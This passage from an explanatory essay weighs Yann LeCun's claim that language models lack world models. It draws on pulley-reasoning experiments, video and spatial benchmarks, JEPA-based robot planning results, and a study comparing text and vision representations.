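The difficulty is the number of possibilities. An LLM can give a probability to every word in its vocabulary because there are only about 100,000 of them. Even a tiny picture of 16 by 16 black or white dots has $2^{256} \approx 10^{77}$ possible forms, so no system can list them all. If it predicts a single picture instead, the usual training penalty pushes it towards an average. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. For a dot that will be either dark (1) or light (0), the prediction $x$ that minimizes the average squared error

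$$\tfrac12 (x-1)^2 + \tfrac12 x^2$$

is $x = \tfrac12$. The system therefore draws a half-faded ball on both sides, which is something that never happens. The Next Web gives LeCun's own example of a camera panning across a room, where nothing in the earlier frames reveals what will come into view.

This is a good argument against predicting one exact picture. It is weaker against systems that sample one possible future at random, as modern video generators do, since these can show a sharp ball on one side. It also doesn't apply directly to an LLM that takes images as input but learns only to predict text about them, because it never has to draw the ball. But such a model may learn from a picture only what helps it predict the text, and captions rarely mention that the cup stayed on the table.

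### Three experiments with pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested physical reasoning with pulleys, which psychologists have long used to study how people imagine machines at work. A pulley system's *mechanical advantage* is the distance you pull the rope divided by the distance the weight rises. With an advantage of 2, you need half the force but must pull twice as far. In simple systems like these, it equals the number of stretches of rope that hold up the weight (W):

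```
  advantage 1         advantage 2         advantage 2

  =========           =========           ============
      |               |       ^ pull      |        |
     (o)              |       |           |       (o)
     | |              |       |           |       | |
     | v pull          \_(o)_/             \_(o)_/  |
     |                    |                   |     v pull
   [ W ]                [ W ]               [ W ]
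```

Counting pulleys is only a heuristic for mechanical advantage. The system on the right has two pulleys but the same advantage as the one in the middle, because its upper pulley only changes the direction of the pull.

The models received each diagram as code instead of a picture. The code was in TikZ, a language for drawing figures, and gave the position of every rope and pulley as numbers. The researchers thought the models were unlikely to have trained on pulley problems in this form, but couldn't rule it out.

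Four models (two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus) each estimated the advantage of 810 systems, five times per system. They were right 23% to 26% of the time. The true values ran from 1 to 5, so random guesses in that range would be right 20% of the time.

However, their estimates tended to rise with the true advantage, which explained 42% of the variation in GPT-4o's average estimates and 4% to 18% in the other models'. All four models relied most on the number of pulleys and ignored rope thickness and ceiling height. They also mostly ignored stray pulleys that Robertson and Wolff had added to the code as distractions. Once the researchers allowed for the number of pulleys and other features, only GPT-4o's estimates still rose with the true advantage. The other three models seem to have counted pulleys, sometimes with a little attention to the ropes.

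In the second experiment, the models had to choose whether a working pulley system or one with its parts in random places had the greater mechanical advantage. Both had the same number of pulleys and the same amount of code, so counting couldn't help. The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average, ranging from 71% for GPT-4o to 92% for Claude 3 Opus.

The models' explanations were often wrong even when their choices were right. GPT-4 wrote that one system had more pulleys when both had three. A model's explanation is poor evidence of what it computed, as was also the case with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds.

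The third experiment tested whether models could spot a subtle fault. It used broken systems that looked properly connected but passed no force to the weight. The experiment included only GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with 300 trials each.

| | Working system against a jumble | Working system against a subtly broken one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.0% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4 | 80.1% | Not tested |
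| GPT-4 with vision | 79.2% | Not tested |

GPT-4o's 55.3% is slightly better than chance by the usual statistical test, but the researchers showed every pair in both orders, which provides a check. If GPT-4o had understood some of the pairs, it should have done well on them whichever system came first. Instead, the correlation between its scores in the two orders was −0.28, which gives no evidence that it understood any of them.

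These results fit a model that can identify which parts of a pulley system matter and roughly how they go together, but can't trace how force travels along the rope. This falls short of a transition model, which would have to predict what happens when someone pulls the rope. LeCun could fairly cite the third experiment as support for his claim.

The test has several weaknesses, though. Robertson and Wolff didn't tell the models that one system might be broken. In the third experiment they asked which system would move the block with less force, which implies that both would move it. They also counted "equal" as a wrong answer, and they had no human scores on the same code to compare with the models' scores.

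Reading the code may be the hardest part. Suppose a pulley is a circle centred at (2, 5) with a radius of 0.5, and a rope runs from (2.5, 5) to (2.5, 1). The rope touches the pulley's right edge, because 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the rope's x-coordinate were 2.8, it would miss the pulley. Most people would need to draw the system before they could say whether it worked, so a model that answers wrongly could have misread the geometry rather than misunderstood the physics.

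All four models also date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common. A 2026 model could write out each connection and follow the rope step by step, or run a program to check the coordinates. The experiment shows that a model can identify the relevant features and still miss the mechanism, but it doesn't show that today's models do so on these diagrams.

### Tests with pictures and videos

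In 2025, researchers at Meta, where LeCun still worked, released IntPhys 2, a test that uses videos instead of code. Its method comes from research on babies, who tend to look longer at events that seem impossible. Models and people had to tell possible videos from impossible ones, in which an object might disappear behind a screen, change into something else, jump from one place to another or pass through a solid wall. People were almost always right, while most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing.

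VSI-Bench, from late 2024, tests spatial memory. A model watches a video walkthrough of a home or office, then answers questions such as which of two chairs is closer to the stove. People scored about 79%, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored about 45%. The gap was much smaller on questions about exact sizes and distances, which people are also bad at estimating.

Using the model's explanations of a sample of its mistakes, the VSI-Bench paper also attributes about 71% of them to spatial reasoning rather than to seeing objects or understanding the question. The model often recognized the stove and the chairs but lost track of where they were relative to each other. Having it first write down the position of each object on a grid raised its accuracy on relative distances by about ten percentage points. This improvement is stronger evidence than the explanations that spatial reasoning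 was the problem.

These results are too old to show what GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 can do. Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games jumped during 2026, which shows how quickly models can close such a gap, but the games don't test perspective, hidden objects or camera movement.

### Missing knowledge, poor perception or unreliable use

A wrong answer about an object can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different remedy. One way to separate them is to ask about the same situation in several forms:

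| States the rule | Applies it to a description in words | Applies it to a picture | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Missing knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | No | Poor perception |
| Yes | Only in some versions | Only in some versions | Unreliable use |

Neither the pulley study nor the two visual tests ran this full comparison. Still, missing knowledge is the least likely explanation for the pulley results, because textbooks explain mechanical advantage and the models based their estimates on relevant features. The grid result from VSI-Bench also points to a model using its knowledge unreliably, since writing down positions gave it no new facts about rooms. The failure of three reasoning models to apply the inverse-square law to a list of "outcomes" points the same way. The probes that found "above" and "left" inside a small Llama model suggest that at least some spatial information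 is there to use.

Poor perception is harder to rule out as the cause of failure, especially on IntPhys 2. A model that looks at only a few frames of a video may miss the moment when a ball vanishes. It would then fail a question about object permanence even if it knew that balls don't vanish.

This diagnosis counts only partly against LeCun's claim. A person who knows that objects don't pass through walls still knows it when the camera angle changes, and LeCun could argue that knowledge so easily lost is not much of a world model. But unreliable use is not the fault he predicted in 2022, when he said that the information was absent from text and so no amount of power would help. If the model has the information but often fails to apply it, longer reasoning, better vision or more practice might help.

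All of these tests are also limited in a way that favours the models, because the answers must be in words. A written question can cover whether a wet glass will slip, but not how much tighter to grip it as it starts to slide. People rarely write that kind of knowledge down, and most couldn't put it into words.

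## Robots, cars and the systems LeCun proposes instead

LeCun also cites what machines still can't do as evidence against LLMs. The Next Web reports that at a summit in Paris in July 2026, he said language models pass exams, yet there are no domestic robots or Level 5 self-driving cars. He added that no machine can do what even a house cat can. He also says that no car can learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can.

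### How much the missing robots prove

The argument about cars depends on the term "Level 5", the top of the 0-to-5 scale engineers use to grade self-driving cars. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere a person could drive, while a Level 4 car needs no driver within a certain area or in certain conditions. Waymo has sold rides in cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020, starting in part of Phoenix, Arizona. These taxis are Level 4, so LeCun's statement can be true even though people ride in driverless cars every day. The taxis are weak evidence about LLMs either way, because such cars have relied on specialized sensors, maps and prediction software.

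The 20 hours are also only the last part of a teenager's training. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours and has learned how objects move, what pedestrians do and what hurts. LeCun would agree, since he thinks the practice is so short because of this knowledge. The fair comparison is therefore with a system that first learns about the world in general and then practises one skill.

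The larger problem is that if there are no domestic robots, nobody has built one with LeCun's method either, so their absence is evidence against every method. To show that LLMs are the obstacle, he needs robots that perform better without them.

### How a JEPA works

An LLM predicts data token by token. A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) turns the data into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts only the representation. If a bottle falls and splashes, the representation can include the fact that the floor is wet and leave out the unpredictable position of each drop.

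LeCun was one of the Meta researchers who trained a JEPA on video, as Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe:

```
  clip with        first                      predicted
  parts hidden --> encoder --> predictor -->  representation --+

+--> loss
  complete         second                     actual           |
  clip ----------> encoder ---------------->  representation --+
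```

The first encoder receives a clip with some parts hidden. From its output, the predictor has to work out the representation of the hidden parts. The second encoder receives the complete clip and supplies the right answer. Training reduces the difference

$$L = \lVert P(E(x), m) - \bar E(y) \rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the clip with parts hidden, $y$ is the complete clip and $m$ marks where the hidden parts are. $E$ and $\bar E$ are the two encoders and $P$ is the predictor. The double bars mean that we subtract one list of numbers from the other and add up the sizes of the differences.

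This training can reach zero loss without the system learning anything, because the system produces the targets it has to predict. If both encoders output zeros for every video, the predictor can output zeros too. Researchers call this *collapse*. An LLM can't collapse this way, because its target is the actual next word in the text.

To prevent collapse, V-JEPA 2's training adjusts only the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the loss. The second encoder's parameters $\bar\theta$ slowly follow the first encoder's parameters $\theta$, for example by

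$$\bar\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\bar\theta + 0.001\,\theta$$

at each step. The two encoders therefore can't quickly settle on a constant output together. All zeros would still give a loss of zero, so this makes collapse unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

A newer method, SIGReg, penalizes collapse directly. It takes the representations of many inputs, measures them along random directions, and checks that the values follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. A constant output fails because its variance is 0. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier small JEPA on a block-pushing task. Linear probes could read the block's state almost perfectly with SIGReg ($R^2 = 0.95$), but $R^2$ was 0.00 without it.

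The contrast with LLMs is smaller than LeCun's speeches suggest. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, point out that an LLM's penalty for one token has a similar structure:

$$-\log p(y \mid c) = -\,h(c)\cdot w_y + \log \sum_v e^{h(c)\cdot w_v}.$$

Here $h(c)$ is the LLM's representation of the text so far, $y$ is the next token, and $w_v$ is a list of numbers that stands for token $v$. The first term pulls the representation towards the correct token, and the second prevents collapse by pushing it away from every token in the vocabulary. The main difference is in what each system has to predict. For example, an LLM has to predict whether the next word is "sofa" or "couch", while a JEPA can leave that distinction out of its prediction.

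### Planning with a photograph of the goal

V-JEPA 2 learns what tends to happen in videos, but not what effects a robot's actions have. Assran and colleagues therefore froze its encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on recordings of a robot arm. The predictor takes the representation $z$ of the current camera image, the arm's position $s$ and an action $a$, and predicts the representation of the next image, so it is a world model in LeCun's sense.

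To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the result. The system then looks for the action that minimizes

$$\lVert P(a, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $z_g$ is the representation of the photograph.

Suppose the representation is a single number, the position of the gripper. The gripper is at 0 and the goal is at 10. The system simulates moves of −5, 3 and 8 and predicts positions of −5, 3 and 8, which are 15, 7 and 2 away from the goal. It keeps the best move, 8, tries others close to it, and repeats. In one of the laboratory tests, V-JEPA 2 simulated 800 moves in each of ten rounds. The robot then made one move of at most about 13 centimetres, took a new picture and started again.

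### Picking up cups in unfamiliar laboratories

V-JEPA 2's encoder learned from 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. The robot data was less than 62 hours of people operating an arm by remote control, without labels for the task or for whether it succeeded. Assran and colleagues then used the model, without further training, on the same type of arm in two laboratories that did not appear in the data.

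They compared it with Octo, which copies recorded actions and doesn't predict their results. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
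| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Octo learned from over a million robot recordings and V-JEPA 2 from 23,000, so this is good evidence that a world model can make up for a lack of robot data. The individual figures are rough, because 13 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 85%. Octo is a small model without an LLM at its core, so the result doesn't show that JEPAs beat LLMs.

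A second comparison, between V-JEPA 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos, tests LeCun's view that a system should not predict every visual detail. Cosmos generates video of what will happen. On the same graphics card, it needed four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds. Cosmos never managed to pick up and place an object, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%. Part of the difference may be due to computing power, since Cosmos could try only a tenth as many actions per round. Cosmos isn't an LLM either, so this comparison doesn't directly test LeCun's claim about LLMs.

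The robot also relied on a person to divide the task into stages. To pick up and place an object, it needed three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place, and it switched from one to the next on a fixed schedule. In the comparison with Cosmos, V-JEPA 2 planned only one action ahead. LeCun wants systems that plan "possibly hierarchically", as he put it in a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, but V-JEPA 2 doesn't plan that way.

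The researchers also had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked. Like LLMs, the model is a transformer that predicts one step at a time. Its errors accumulated when it predicted many steps ahead, which is the weakness LeCun attributes to LLMs.

V-JEPA 2 doesn't match the teenager, either. It was trained on video lasting about ten times as long as a 17-year-old has been awake, and then on practice data lasting three times as long as a learner driver's practice. It takes 16 seconds to compute each action, so computing the 18 steps it was allowed for moving a cup would take almost five minutes.

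V-JEPA 2 beat LLM-based systems at predicting a cook's next action. Given kitchen videos that stopped one second before an action began, it had the right action among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged across types of action. PlausiVL, an older 8-billion-parameter system that uses an LLM, scored 27.6%. This supports LeCun's complaint that LLMs are poor at video. It is less relevant to his claim about planning, because V-JEPA 2 was predicting someone else's next action, not the result of its own.

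### Robots built on language models

A *vision-language-action model* takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements. π0-FAST and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, both start from a small LLM that also takes images, and then learn to imitate recorded robot movements. This training doesn't require them to predict the result of a movement. Good performance would therefore show that an LLM is useful inside a robot, but not that the LLM has a world model.

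In October 2026, a team at Meta tested both against a much larger successor to V-JEPA 2's robot model. LeCun had left the company and was not an author. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 12 types of robot. This time the robot received only one photograph, which showed the final result. These are the success rates on a real arm:

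| Model | Form of the goal | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | Photograph | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues warn that the two kinds of model are not directly comparable, because a photograph shows where the object should end up more exactly than a sentence does. Even so, the LLM-based models did better on the hardest task, which is difficult to explain if LLMs are useless for physical work.

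π0.5 scored 0% on lifting, even though it picked up an object and placed it elsewhere in 53% of trials, which requires lifting it. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it failed because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data. This fits LeCun's complaint that a system can seem competent until someone asks for the same thing in a different way.

Fu and colleagues found a smaller gap when all the models learned from the same recordings. They gave each model 90 trials on three tasks with a real robot. Their JEPA, which learns to predict states and to choose actions at the same time, succeeded in 30. A version that used a later V-JEPA 2 encoder succeeded in 32, π0.5 in 26, and Diffusion Policy, an older method that imitates recorded actions, in 35. Differences this small could be due to chance. The JEPA also chose its actions directly in these trials, rather than planning by comparing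 predicted results.

In simulation, Fu and colleagues' JEPA planned its actions and reached the goal 93.5% of the time across ten tasks, compared with 50.9% for the earlier JEPA, which also plans. In a test on four tasks, it succeeded 86.7% of the time by choosing its actions directly, without planning, so planning doesn't explain most of its success. When the goals were 100 steps away on four of the tasks, it succeeded only 46.2% of the time.

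In another simulated comparison, *La-JEPA* (2026) reports a 95.2% success rate for a compact JEPA and 79.9% for JEPA-WAM, which is built on Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5. Both did much worse when the test varied the scenes at random, with rates falling to 56.5% and 36.9%. The LLM gave JEPA-WAM no visible advantage in either test.

LeCun and his colleagues have also combined the two approaches. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) applies the JEPA idea to LLM training. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) reports that a JEPA with 1.6 billion parameters matches some older LLM-based systems on questions about pictures. According to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026), LeCun and three colleagues have developed a world model that adapts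 while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

### Hands, speed, data or a world model

The robot's hardware can't explain most of these failures. People recorded the training data by operating the same type of arm by remote control, so the arm can move cups when a person controls it. Better hands would matter more for a slippery glass, because the robots in these tests had simple grippers and relied mainly on cameras.

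Speed is a more serious limit. The largest RoboJEPA model needs several seconds to plan, even on multiple graphics processors, which is fast enough for putting a cup on a table but too slow for catching one.

Data are probably the biggest limit. Only 6,692 hours of RoboJEPA's video include a record of the robot's actions. LeCun estimates that the internet text available to LLMs would take 400,000 years to read at eight hours a day. That is over a billion hours, more than 150,000 times the robot figure. Zholus and colleagues find that their models have learned almost all they can from their data, and think further progress will need more varied recordings.

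The same study also supports LeCun's view that a robot benefits from a good world model. In simulation, the models that predicted future states more accurately were better at planning. The models first learned to move the arm, then to hold an object while moving, then to reach around an obstacle, and finally to push an object to a new place. No model trained with fewer than about $10^{22}$ calculations managed the pushing task.

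This is evidence that a better world model makes a JEPA robot more capable. It doesn't show that LLM-based robots fail because they lack one, since they also had little robot data. To test that, researchers could train both kinds of model on the same recordings, give them the same goals, and measure how well each predicts the results of its own movements.

### A small text model that agrees with vision models

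The press presented the October 2026 paper by Balestriero and LeCun as a more direct victory over LLMs. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, reports the claim that a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size, and quotes an influencer who said LeCun had been right. LeCun has a commercial interest in such results through AMI Labs.

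What Balestriero and LeCun measured is narrower. They took 1,024 pictures with captions. For a picture of a lighthouse, say, a vision model finds the ten other pictures that it represents most similarly. A text model does the same with the captions, starting from the caption of the lighthouse. If three of the ten captions belong to three of the ten pictures, the two models share three neighbours. The score is the average over all 1,024 pictures. These are the results with DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images alone:

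| Text model | Parameters | Shared neighbours out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA | 109 million | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 1.54 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 1.51 |
| Next-token model trained on the JEPA's texts | 109 million | 1.11 |
| Chance | | 0.10 |

The text JEPA learns to give similar representations to different texts about the same picture, so it ignores their wording and keeps what they have in common. In a fair test against the next-token model of the same size, the JEPA needed only 21.6 million training samples to reach the score that the other model reached with 900 million.

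The comparison with the large LLMs is less fair. An image captioner wrote two of the three texts for each picture. The captioner combined an LLM, Llama 3 8B, with a vision model trained on pairs of images and texts. The JEPA never received a picture, but it learned from descriptions by a system that had. When text-only paraphrases replaced the captioner's descriptions in a test, the score fell from 1.07 to 0.60. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this as the main caveat. One of their four training runs, which used a different SIGReg setting, also scored only 1.21, below the large LLMs, though the four averaged 1.68.

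It is also unclear how much the measure reveals about a model's picture of the world. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the evidence for agreement between vision and language models is fragile and depends on how researchers test it. When there are more pictures to choose from, a vision model may match a car with others in the same pose, while a language model matches it with cars of the same make. Koepke and colleagues explain that both models can get better at finding similar examples without agreeing more. However, Balestriero and LeCun's JEPA kept its lead on a set of 5,000 pictures.

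Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, under ideal conditions, JEPAs trained separately on images and on text learn the same representation, apart from a rotation. They note that none of their experiments meets those conditions exactly, and that their analysis does not cover JEPAs used as world models.

The paper therefore supports the claim that predicting the next token is an inefficient way to learn which scenes look alike. It doesn't test whether an LLM retrieves its answers, plans, or predicts the results of actions, because its measure involves no actions or change over time. One result counts slightly against LeCun's view that text leaves out what matters about the physical world. Qwen2.5-72B, trained only on text, agreed with a vision model about 15 times as often as expected by chance.
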